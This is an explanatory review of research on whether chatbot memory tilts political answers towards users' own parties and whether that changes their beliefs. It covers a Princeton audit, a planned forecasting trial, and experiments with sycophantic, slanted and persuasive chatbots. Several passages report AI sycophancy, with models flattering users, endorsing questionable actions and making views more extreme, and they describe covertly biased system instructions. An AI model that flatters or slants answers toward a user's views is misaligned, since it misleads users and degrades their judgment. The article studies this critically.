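The Center for Information Technology Policy attributes the slant mainly to what answers emphasise, because it found no substantial differences in their sources or tone. In the first version of its findings, published on November 9, it reported that answers with memory on cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter. It called these differences significant, which seems to conflict with its summary, but a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter much. Dropping a sentence or two could change an answer's emphasis without changing its sources, although the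 3% figure doesn't show which sentences were dropped. Hagar found far larger changes in citations, but these came mostly from notes that named a favourite publisher, and many ordinary accounts may not have such notes.

The analysis is preliminary, according to both this version and the one the Center for Information Technology Policy posted on November 18. The main figures are the same in both, and the Center says they may change as it refines the method and data. It is preparing a more complete report with further experiments and audits.

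The study's design could have biased the estimate in either direction. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software removed sensitive details. If the hidden passages were the most personal ones, the judges may have missed some of the slant. But people probably talk to chatbots about politics more than usual in the last week of a campaign, so the accounts may have contained more political material than in an ordinary month.

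The average shift is also small enough to be consistent with the students' results. A tenth of a standard deviation is at most 0.15 points on the 4-point scale that Jain and colleagues used, and a study of 38 people was unlikely to detect a shift that small.

### Whether so small a shift matters

The average shift in a single answer is close to negligible. It equals one answer in twelve moving by a full point on the judges' scale while the rest stay the same. Ana could get a larger change by asking the same question again with the same settings. If a reader gives the chatbot only partial weight, their own beliefs would also move by only part of any shift in its answers. Neither study measured changes in users' political beliefs. Jain and colleagues leave that to future research, and the Princeton audit compared only answers.

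Some people think two voters who ask the same factual question should get the same answer, and they would object to the shift even if it changed nobody's mind. Others care more about whether each answer is balanced, and by that standard memory sometimes helps. Turning memory on moved the Ohio Republican's answer from favouring the Democratic side to balanced, and the Michigan Democrat's from balanced to one-sided. An average shift towards the user's party counts both as the same kind of change.

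The case for concern is stronger over many answers. Random variation tilts some answers left and others right, so its effect on a regular user tends to average out, while a lean towards the user's party persists. If the random variation in a single answer had a standard deviation of 0.5, on the scale where the lean is 0.10, it would be five times the size of the lean. Averaged over 100 answers, that standard deviation would fall to 0.05, half the size of the lean.

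Few people ask a chatbot 100 questions about an election. A consistent political lean in the answers people read is a reason to measure their beliefs over time, but it isn't yet evidence that those beliefs have changed.

In the audit, the change in slant also varied with the kind of question and was largest for questions about news. The researchers chose the mix of questions, so the average change would be larger in ordinary use if people mostly ask ChatGPT about the day's news and seldom ask about candidates' positions.

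Memory moves answers towards the Democratic side for Democrats and towards the Republican side for Republicans, so any effects on the vote would tend to cancel out, unlike a slight push in one direction, which can decide a close race when it reaches millions of users. Small effects could still add up to a wider gap between the two groups and more people who keep views they might otherwise have changed.

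An average over all users may hide a strong effect on a few. Few users in Dash and colleagues' data had a political opinion stored, and the students' results suggest that answers shift when a model can infer the user's views. If one user in five accounted for the whole average in the Princeton audit, the shift for those users would be 0.5 standard deviations, or about 0.4 points. In *AI Pandering*, where simulated partisans talked only about politics, chatbots moved towards their views in most cases. The Princeton researchers asked participants about their ideology and their use of ChatGPT, so they could check whether the shift is concentrated among a few users.

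People whose chat histories are most political are often the hardest to persuade. Someone who has argued about tariffs with ChatGPT for a year probably already knows the arguments in a slanted answer. But a user who has never mentioned politics gives the model little information for tailoring its political answers. Memory may therefore have the most effect on people who have revealed a leaning but haven't settled on a view.

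## The trial that randomises memory and measures users' beliefs

To find out whether memory changes beliefs, researchers have to assign memory at random and then ask users what they believe. Akbulut and colleagues assigned memory at random, but their main outcomes concerned how people related to the chatbot, such as closeness, over-reliance and self-disclosure. Michael Thaler and Ze Wang of University College London have run a trial that measures political beliefs.

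Thaler and Wang registered their plan in August 2026 and have since recruited 1,000 participants in the United States. As of early December, they have not published any results. They invited outsiders to predict the findings in a survey that closed on November 14, and EconPapers' *Details about Michael Thaler*, a list of his papers updated on November 16, includes none from the trial. The plan is detailed enough to show what the results could and couldn't establish.

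### From an interview to a forecast

Each participant first spends five minutes discussing President Trump's policies on trade and the economy with an AI interviewer that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The interviewer covers the two topics in random order. On each, it asks which issues matter most to the participant, then how they feel about those issues, and then whether they expect public approval to go up or down. Thaler and Wang use the last answer as the participant's prior and record it only as "increase" or "decrease".

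Participants then fill in a list of choices that measures how much they would pay for memory. They learn their condition only after that. A computer assigns 20% of them to work without AI and gives the rest an AI assistant, nearly always with a randomly chosen memory setting. Out of 1,000 people, 200 get no AI, 392 get an assistant with memory off, 392 get one with memory on, and 16 get a setting they chose themselves.

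Each participant then makes two forecasts, one about Trump's approval rating on trade and one about his rating on the economy. For each, they see the current rating in an average of polls and give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it will increase over the next month. Participants with an assistant can click a button to open a three-minute chat with it. The assistant is also GPT-5.6 Sol, and it searches the web for its first reply. The first request asks for the assistant's prediction unless the participant changes it. Thaler and Wang use the probability in the first reply as "the AI's prediction". The assistant can read the interview only when memory is on.

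Finally, participants enter their own forecast, which is their posterior, and report how confident they are in it.

### Why an honest forecast pays best

One of the two forecasts, picked at random, determines whether the participant wins a bonus of up to $2. If p is the probability they reported, their chance of winning is 1 − (1 − p)² if approval rises and 1 − p² if it doesn't.

Suppose Ana believes there is a 70% chance that approval will rise. She could report that figure, play it down or exaggerate it:

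| Ana reports | Chance of winning if approval rises | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance, given her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 75% |

Reporting her true belief gives her the best chance. Any other report lowers that chance by the square of its distance from that belief, so exaggerating by 20 points lowers it by 0.2², or 4 percentage points.

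Hossain and Okui (2013) introduced this kind of payment in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. The prize is fixed, and the forecast affects only the chance of winning it. If the prize varied instead, cautious people might report a forecast close to 50% to avoid a very low payment.

The payment rule gives people little incentive to avoid small departures from the truth. A 10-point exaggeration lowers Ana's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 2 cents, and only if that forecast is the one that counts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the same rule on students who already knew the correct probability. Many students who saw the exact chances of winning attached to each report gave a wrong figure, usually one too close to 50%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), the error rate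 was above 40% and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Students who didn't see the chances of winning made far fewer errors and showed no systematic bias.

Thaler and Wang don't specify in their registration how much of the formula participants see. If everyone's report moved a fifth of the way towards 50%, a true 5-point widening of the gap between two groups would appear as 4 points. This would make memory's effect look smaller but wouldn't create an effect where none existed.

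### What the main regression measures

The main analysis asks whether memory widens the gap between people who expected approval to rise and people who expected it to fall. Thaler and Wang run it twice, first on the AI's predictions and then on users' posteriors. With letters chosen here for convenience, the equation is:

prediction = topic term + G × Increase + M × On + D × (Increase × On) + error

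"Increase" is 1 for a participant who expected approval to rise and 0 for one who expected it to fall. "On" is 1 with memory on and 0 with memory off. The topic term lets the average prediction differ between trade and the economy.

The average gap between the two groups is G with memory off and G + D with memory on. The interaction term D is therefore the number of points by which memory widens the gap, or narrows it if D is negative. M is the change that memory makes in the "decrease" group. If memory made every prediction more optimistic by the same amount, M would be positive and D would be zero.

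The earlier example, in which Ana starts at 70% and Ben at 30%, shows how this works if we let them stand for the two groups and treat the numbers as forecasts of Trump's approval:

| | AI's predictions | Users' posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| "Increase" group, memory off | 40% | 55% |
| "Decrease" group, memory off | 40% | 35% |
| "Increase" group, memory on | 45% | 58% |
| "Decrease" group, memory on | 35% | 32% |
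| G, the gap with memory off | 0 points | 21 points |
| D, the widening caused by memory | 10 points | 5 points |

(The last two rows use unrounded figures.)

For the AI's predictions, G should be close to zero, because an assistant that can't read the interview has no information about the user's prior. A large G would suggest that participants revealed their views in some other way, perhaps by rewriting the first request. For participants' posteriors, G should be well above zero, because the two groups disagreed before they saw any prediction.

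A positive D could mean that memory raised predictions among people who expected an increase, lowered them among people who expected a decrease, or did both. Thaler and Wang plan to test the two groups separately, but only as an exploratory analysis. They also account for each person making two forecasts, which are probably similar and so contain less information than forecasts from two different people.

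### The same request with the opposite memory setting

If the assistant tells Ana 45% with memory on, Thaler and Wang can find out what it would have told her with memory off by sending the model the same request without the interview. For people in the memory-off group, they add the interview instead. Each prediction a participant saw therefore has a counterfactual, which is the prediction they would have seen in the other group.

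These pairs make the test of the AI's predictions much more precise because the same interviews appear under both memory settings. Otherwise, people in the memory-on group might happen to have given more forceful interviews than those in the memory-off group. Answers still vary randomly, but this variation tends to cancel out over hundreds of pairs.

The news might change between the live chat and the later request, so the web search could return different articles. This should affect both settings about equally, since roughly half of the live predictions used memory and half didn't. Thaler and Wang may also repeat the requests with other models, which would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is unusual.

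Beliefs have no such counterfactual partners, so the test of posteriors has to compare different people.

### Grouping people by party

Thaler and Wang will repeat both analyses with Republicans and Democrats in place of the "increase" and "decrease" groups. The groupings overlap, but a Republican can expect Trump's approval to fall and a Democrat can expect it to rise. These cases help distinguish between two things the AI might be doing.

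Suppose Ana is a Republican who expects approval on trade to fall. If the assistant repeats users' forecasts back to them, memory will lower its prediction for her. If it gives users news that their side would like, memory will raise it. With many users like Ana, the trial could test these explanations. If memory widened the gap in predictions between users who expected an increase and users who expected a decrease, but not between Republicans and Democrats, that would point to the first explanation. The reverse would point to the second. If nearly all Republicans in the trial expected an increase and nearly all Democrats a decrease, the two comparisons would give about the same answer and couldn't distinguish the explanations.

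The distinction between what people want and what they expect is central to the model by Egorov and Sonin, who propose varying stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. In the interviews, participants say both how they feel about a policy and where they think approval is heading, but neither is assigned by the researchers, and the two tend to go together. Researchers could vary them independently by editing the transcripts and asking the AI for new predictions, but this would show only how the AI responds, not what users would believe.

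### Whether users allow for the AI's lean

Memory could widen the gap in the AI's predictions without widening the gap in users' beliefs, if users realise that the assistant has read their interview and adjust for that. To test this, Thaler and Wang plan to estimate how much weight users put on their own prior and on the AI's prediction, and whether memory changes either weight.

This requires a prior expressed as a percentage, which the interview doesn't supply. Thaler and Wang will therefore train a statistical model on the no-AI group's forecasts and use it to estimate what each person with an assistant would have predicted alone. They will then regress posteriors on the estimated prior, the AI's prediction, the memory setting, and the interactions of memory with the first two.

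A version of this analysis in log odds corresponds to the updating rule described earlier, where a is the weight on the user's prior P, b is the weight on the AI's estimate, and k is the fraction of the prior that memory adds to that estimate. The rule implies different results for different kinds of user:

- Users who don't notice the lean combine the two numbers as they would with memory off, so neither weight changes. This is what correlation neglect would look like.
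- Users who allow for the lean exactly will subtract kP from the AI's estimate. Their posterior is aP + b(AI − kP), which equals (a − bk)P + b × AI. The weight on the prior falls, from 0.5 to about 0.38 in the example of Ana and Ben, while the weight on the AI stays the same.
- Users who simply trust the assistant less when it has read their interview give less weight to its prediction and more to their own prior.

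This analysis is the most fragile part of the plan. The estimated prior will miss some of what each person thinks, because it comes from only about 400 forecasts by 200 people. With memory on, the assistant has read the interview, so its prediction may reflect some of what the estimate missed. The regression would then attribute part of the user's own opinion to the AI's influence, overestimating the weight on the AI and underestimating the weight on the prior. Users who made no correction for the lean could therefore appear to have partly corrected for it.

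People in the no-AI group also earn money for accuracy, so they could open ChatGPT in another browser tab. If many did, their forecasts would not show what people think without AI.

### What memory is worth to users

Before their assignment, participants make 11 choices between memory on with one bonus and memory off with another. Suppose, with invented amounts, that Ana chooses memory on when memory off would pay her 20 cents more, but chooses memory off when it would pay 30 cents more. Memory is then worth between 20 and 30 cents to her. Someone who dislikes the idea of the assistant reading the interview might accept memory only if it came with a larger bonus than memory off, so their willingness to pay would be negative.

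Participants have an incentive to choose honestly, because the computer may pick a row and carry out their choice. The incentive is not very strong, since this happens to only 2% of the people with an assistant.

Memory can't be worth more than 50 cents to someone who cares only about the forecasting bonus. A person who knows nothing can report 50% and win the $2 bonus three times out of four, so even a perfect forecast would add only 25 percentage points to the chance of winning. Participants who offer more than 50 cents must want memory for some other reason, such as curiosity or the pleasure of a personal answer.

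Thaler and Wang may also check whether memory has a larger effect on the beliefs of people who value it more. If it does, the average effect in the randomised groups would understate the effect on people who would choose to have memory. The 16 participants who receive their own choice are too few to show this directly, but the randomised groups can, because everyone fills in the list before assignment. The answers measure what memory is worth for one short task, so they may be a poor guide to the value of a chatbot that remembers someone's allergies and unfinished projects.

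### What each result would mean

If memory widens the gap in both the AI's predictions and users' posteriors, the trial will show that memory can polarise political forecasts compared with having memory off. The sizes of the two effects would help to explain how. In the example, a 10-point widening in the predictions produced a 5-point widening in beliefs, as we would expect if people give the AI about half the weight. If beliefs moved apart by more than the predictions did, something else must have contributed, such as the rest of the three-minute chat.

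Even then, people's beliefs might end up closer together with an assistant that has memory than with no assistant, as in the example. None of the registered hypotheses compares the gap in beliefs with the gap in the no-AI group, although the data would allow it.

If only the AI's predictions shift, the most obvious explanation is that users ignored the assistant or allowed for its lean, but the trial is also better at detecting changes in predictions than changes in beliefs, which could produce the same result. Thaler and Wang left blank the registration field for the smallest effect they expect to detect, but it can be roughly estimated. If people's forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points, each person's two forecasts correlate at 0.5, the priors split evenly and everyone uses the assistant, the standard error of D for beliefs is about 3 points. The trial would then have an 80% chance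 of detecting a widening of about 9 points, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a widening of 5.

The AI's predictions probably vary much less than people's do, and each can be compared with its counterfactual, so the trial could detect a far smaller shift in the AI's predictions than in users' beliefs. The trial would therefore be likely to find a clear effect on predictions and an unclear one on beliefs, even if users accepted the AI's lean without question. In that case, the width of the interval around D matters more than whether it includes zero. An interval from −1 to +2 points would be good evidence that beliefs barely moved, but one from −3 to +9 would be weak evidence either way.

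If neither shifts, GPT-5.6 Sol probably doesn't slant this kind of forecast towards the user. That would be reassuring about numerical forecasts but less so about other answers, because here the assistant has just searched the web and can base its forecast on current polls. A question such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?" leaves much more room for choosing what to emphasise. The Center for Information Technology Policy found a small shift towards users' own parties on such questions, and a null result here wouldn't contradict that finding.

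Users' beliefs could also shift without a change in the AI's predictions. Thaler and Wang use only the prediction in the AI's first reply, but users can keep talking, and an assistant that knows their views might support those views in later replies. D could be negative if the assistant uses what it has read to challenge people's forecasts more effectively.

### A fresh memory of the same topic

The assistant in the trial receives an interview that ended minutes earlier, covers the same policies as the forecast and includes the user's opinion about where approval is heading. Few real memories are as relevant or as sure to reach the model, so in this respect the result may overstate the effect of memory in an ordinary chat.

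Other features of the trial could make the effect smaller than in real use. The assistant reads the interview itself rather than notes on it, and in experiments by Bensal and colleagues, short notes influenced models more than whole conversations did. Participants have also put a price on memory and learned their setting shortly before the chat, so they may be more alert to a political slant in the assistant's answers than someone who switched memory on a year ago and forgot about it. And a single session can't show whether the effect grows or fades with repeated use.

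A single session on a set topic can also be a poor guide to everyday chats. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation.

### A forecast and a direction

The trial measures what people expect to happen to Trump's approval rating, not what they think of his policies. The bonus also gives participants a reason to set their loyalties aside, and ordinary users have no such reason. Memory might therefore affect opinions about tariffs more or less than it affects these forecasts, and the trial can't show which.

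Forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked against the actual ratings, and Thaler and Wang plan to compare accuracy across the three conditions. But everyone forecasts the same two ratings over roughly the same period. If both ratings rose, conditions with more optimistic forecasts would look more accurate, even if there was no good reason for the optimism.

Because the trial records only the direction of each user's prior, it also can't directly show whether memory keeps individuals closer to their own priors, though it can show whether memory polarises the two groups relative to memory off. Suppose memory raises the average posterior in the "increase" group from 62% to 67%. That change is towards the prior of someone who started at 70%, but away from the prior of someone who started at 60%.

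Asking for the prior before the assignment means that memory can't have influenced the answer. But Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, point out that an early question can change how people react to the treatment. Someone who has just told an interviewer that approval will rise may be more reluctant to forecast a fall.

### People who never open the assistant

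Thaler and Wang plan to leave out any forecast for which a participant had an assistant but didn't use it. This is risky because participants learn their memory setting before they decide whether to use the assistant. If the setting affects that decision, the remaining participants in the two groups will no longer be alike.

An extreme example shows how much this could matter. Suppose memory changes nobody's belief. Half of the "increase" group end at 80% and half at 60%, while half of the "decrease" group end at 20% and half at 40%. With memory off, everyone clicks, and the groups average 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. With memory on, the people with the strongest views don't click. The analysis then includes only the people at 60% and 40%, so the gap is 20 points and memory appears to have halved it. If instead the people with milder views didn't click, the gap would be 60 points and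 memory would appear to polarise.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this kind of bias can go in either direction and be of any size. They also found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had selected or adjusted their data using something the treatment could have affected.

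This problem is mostly limited to the test of beliefs, because the test of the AI's predictions uses counterfactual pairs that compare the same interviews under both settings. Thaler and Wang plan to check whether memory changes how often people use the assistant, and a large difference would be a warning sign. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because memory could attract some people and put off as many others.

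A safer analysis would keep everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they clicked. It would measure the effect of offering an assistant with memory, which is smaller than the effect on those who use it. If 80% of people clicked and memory widened the gap among them by 5 points, the gap among everyone would widen by about 4 points, assuming users and non-users were otherwise alike. The trial already collects the forecasts this analysis needs.

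## What other trials show about chatbots and political beliefs

Memory can change a user's beliefs only if it changes the chatbot's answers and those answers change the user's mind. Until Thaler and Wang publish their results, the best evidence on whether different answers change minds comes from trials in which researchers changed the answers directly, usually by giving the chatbot hidden instructions. Some trials made the chatbot agree with the user, some made it take a political party's positions, and others made it argue against the user's views. None of these trials varied memory, and most changed the answers far more than memory does.

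### Chatbots told to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version prompted to validate their views, another with a version prompted to question them, and a third with an ordinary version. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the chat.

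*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the chat about pets, the agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28. If supporters and opponents of gun control each became 2.68 points more extreme, the gap between them would grow by about 5 points. The ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one.

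The second experiment changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5 with 1,019 people. The third tested which part of an agreeable answer changes attitudes. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that it had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supplied one-sided facts, and the rest only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no such difference, although validation made the chats more enjoyable.

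The Princeton audit found that memory mainly changed what ChatGPT's answers emphasised. An answer could still shift a user's belief through the facts it selects, even if it never praises the user.

Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, flattery does no harm if users expect it and correct for it, but someone who thinks a flattering chatbot is neutral has no reason to correct for its flattery. With ordinary chatbots, however, Rathje and colleagues found no clear effect on how extreme people's views were, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

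Their experiment also gives a rough idea of how much one-sided arguments widen the gap between opposed groups. The share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning was 62% in the ordinary chats and 77% in the more flattering version, which left the gap 0.18 standard deviations wider than the ordinary chatbot did. That is about 0.012 standard deviations per percentage point. At the same rate, if memory raised the share of supporting arguments by five points, the gap would be 0.06 standard deviations wider than with memory off. The five points are only an illustration, since the studies of how memory affects chatbots' answers didn't count arguments in this way.

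Confidence can rise even when positions don't become more extreme. People who talked to Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot became more confident that they had made the best decision, even though opposed groups had moved closer together. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds with an unmodified chatbot. This is a change from people's own earlier answers, so some of the increase might have happened without a chatbot.

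### Agreement about personal conflicts

The evidence that people like agreeable answers comes mainly from studies of personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test questions came from Reddit users who asked whether they had behaved badly, such as a person who left rubbish in a park with no bins. The models endorsed the behaviour in 51% of such cases, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

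Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A 2025 preprint of the same title describes two of them. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either an answer that took their side or one that matched what most people thought. Those who read the supportive answer gave ratings about 62% higher for how right they were. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat, and the difference was 25%. These are relative differences, so a rise from 4 to 5 on a rating scale would be 25%. The supportive answers also made people less willing to repair the relationship, and participants rated those answers as better and more trustworthy.

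The researchers checked that their agreeable model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the treatment was realistic in that respect. But they compared it with a model they had made less agreeable, rather than with no chatbot. The measured difference therefore combines the harm done by the agreeable model with any good done by the less agreeable one.

People also seem to want only a limited amount of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-flattering chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. Users may like about the amount of agreement they already get. If so, they probably wouldn't complain about a memory that tilts answers slightly towards their views, and companies that rely on users' ratings might not notice the tilt.

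### Answers that favour one side

A chatbot can also slant an answer without knowing anything about the reader. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short accounts of two events that few Americans know well, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that demanded more academic representation for ethnic minorities. The 1,912 participants read Wikipedia's account, one GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request, or one it wrote with a liberal or conservative slant. All of GPT-4o's accounts were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis.

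Participants then rated their opinions on related issues, such as whether labour strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an average of 3.47 after Wikipedia's account and 3.57 after GPT-4o's neutral one. Nobody had asked GPT-4o to slant the neutral account, but opinions after it were still more liberal, by 2.5% of the scale's range. The liberal accounts moved liberals, moderates and conservatives to the left, while the conservative accounts moved mainly conservatives to the right.

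A chatbot that remembers its users' politics would tend to give conservative framing to conservatives and liberal framing to liberals, and in this trial both combinations shifted readers' views. Memory could therefore widen the gap between the two groups, even though conservative framing had only a weak effect on liberals. Memory would probably widen it less on well-known subjects. Karell suspects that accounts of the September 11 attacks would not have shifted readers' views, because people already have firm opinions about them.

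Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used chatbots with much stronger political slants in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, who each talked to a neutral, liberal or conservative version of GPT-3.5. The biased versions had hidden instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat." Participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after sending the chatbot at least three messages. Conservatives usually support one topic (for example, covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage), and liberals usually support the other (for example, the Lacey Act, a conservation law from 1900).

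The table shows how each biased chatbot changed opinions compared with the neutral one. Positive numbers indicate shifts towards the conservative position. A coefficient of 1 means the odds of a larger shift in that direction were about 2.7 times as high.

| Participants and chatbot | Topic conservatives usually support | Topic liberals usually support |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, liberal chatbot | −0.85 | 0.01 (n.s.) |
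| Democrats, conservative chatbot | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | −0.79 | 0.20 (n.s.) |
| Republicans, conservative chatbot | 0.19 (n.s.) | 1.42 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Fisher and colleagues stress that people moved towards the views of a chatbot on the opposite political side. The results for people whose chatbot was on their own side are more relevant to memory. Democrats with a liberal chatbot turned further against the conservative topic, and Republicans with a conservative chatbot turned further against the liberal one. Neither group became significantly more favourable to its own side's topic. Republicans may already have supported the conservative topic too strongly to move much further. On the liberal topic, even the neutral chatbot moved people to the left, so the liberal chatbot could add little to that shift.

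In a second task, participants acted as mayors and divided a budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. The chatbot commented on their first plan, and they could then revise it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Chatbots slanted towards the user's own party also changed people's budgets compared with the neutral one, in all four areas for both parties. This is the trial's clearest evidence that such chatbots can push the parties apart.

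In *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025), about half of the participants who talked to a biased chatbot later identified it as biased, but their opinions changed as much as the opinions of those who didn't identify the bias. Participants who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. The researchers measured opinions only straight after the chats, so the trial can't show how long the changes lasted.

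### What knowing the user adds to persuasion

Memory might also make a chatbot more persuasive by helping it choose arguments that suit the person. The largest trial of AI persuasion so far suggests that tailoring arguments this way adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talk to one of 19 models. In conversations averaging nine minutes, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

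A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points towards its position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Chatbots were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

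Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, they added the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on conversations labelled with people's attitudes and nine personal details, such as age and party. In the third, a separate model used the same kinds of information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about as much as one or two extra facts, and no method added more than 1 point.

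The simplest method closely resembles memory, since it gives the model a note of what the user thinks and why. But the researchers had already decided which side the model would argue for, whereas in a normal chat, memory can change which side an answer favours. Ana and Ben would have heard the same side of the tariff debate, with arguments chosen to suit each of them. In the updating rule, the trial is therefore evidence about b, the weight that users give the chatbot, but not about k, the amount by which the chatbot shifts its estimate towards them. It gives a reason to doubt that memory makes chatbots much better at changing people's minds, but it doesn't show that memory has no effect on beliefs.

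The trial also provides some of the best evidence on how long such changes last. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

### Chatbots told to argue back

Chatbots can also bring people's political views closer together when researchers instruct them to. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much the United States should support Ukraine. The trial excluded people who chose the middle option, which was to keep support at its current level. Participants then talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot had fact-checked arguments and was instructed to move the person to the middle.

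The treatment brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control chat did. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points. But most participants in both groups gave the same answer straight after the chat as before it. Walter surveyed the participants again about 29 days later, disguising the survey as an unrelated study, and 70% took part. The effect was still statistically significant.

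The control group is at least as relevant to memory, because its chatbot also knew each participant's initial opinion and was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their position. That is close to what critics fear from a chatbot with a political memory, yet the gap between liberals and conservatives in this group didn't change. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the chatbot was also instructed to keep people from changing their opinions, and there was no group without a political chat. If people would otherwise have moved towards the middle, a chatbot that prevented this was reinforcing their views.

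Walter's second trial, with 838 people, compared three ways of moderating opinions on immigration: a chat with GPT-4o, a chat with another participant who could earn $1 for succeeding, and a written list of the same arguments. Opinions moved towards the middle in all three groups, but the shift was not significant in the human chats, and the groups did not differ significantly. People enjoyed the AI chat most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but it was no more persuasive than the list. Learning something new and trusting the source predicted a change of opinion.

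This second trial had no untreated group, so its before-and-after changes are hard to interpret. Some people choose an extreme answer partly by chance and a milder one when asked again. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments that show how large this shift can be. They asked 1,035 Americans about four issues, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine, and picked the issue on which each person's view was most extreme. GPT-4o mini then argued against that view with one group and chatted about firefighters with a control group.

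In two experiments by Hruschka and Appel, the extremity of participants' views, measured straight after the chat on a scale from 0 to 5, fell by an average of 0.55 points in one and 0.63 in the other across all groups. In the groups where the chatbot argued back, the arguing accounted for only about 0.3 points of the fall (d = 0.27 to 0.28, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Roughly half of the fall in those groups would probably have happened after a chat about an unrelated topic, firefighters. The effect of arguing back is clear only when the two experiments are combined, because the groups in the first one did not differ significantly.

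A blunt chatbot made users' views less extreme by as much as a receptive one, which listened and acknowledged their points. But users felt better about people who disagreed with them after talking to the receptive chatbot than after the blunt one. In the first experiment, the difference was 0.33 to 0.55 standard deviations on two measures.

Two other trials changed which political side the chatbot seemed to speak for. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 participants took part, and some spent five minutes learning about environmental policy from a chatbot that played a typical Republican. This reduced their animosity compared with a debate about cats and dogs. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a trial with 1,983 people in which the chatbot either disagreed with them from their own side or agreed with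 them from the other side. Agreement may therefore soften a political divide, rather than harden it, when it seems to come from an opponent. An ordinary chatbot that draws on memory doesn't present itself as an opponent, so its agreement may not have this benefit.

All of these chatbots had instructions to moderate, contradict or surprise people. The trials show that a chatbot can narrow a political gap, but not whether one would do so without such instructions.

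### Reddit comments before and after ChatGPT

Trials last minutes, so they don't show what happens when millions of people use chatbots for months. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines this using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It compares the three months before ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022 with the three months after, and subtracts the change over the same months a year earlier.

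The study measured a comment's slant by counting phrases that one party in Congress used more than the other in 2021, such as "gun violence" or "gas prices". After ChatGPT's launch, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their side. Comments also became less toxic, enough to move a typical comment into roughly the least toxic 20%.

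Wang and colleagues attribute the growing divide to comments written with AI, which tended to echo the post they replied to. But they had no record of who used AI, so they inferred it from the writing. Their detector gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of being human, even though three of the four periods in the study came before ChatGPT existed. It must therefore have mistaken much human writing for AI writing.

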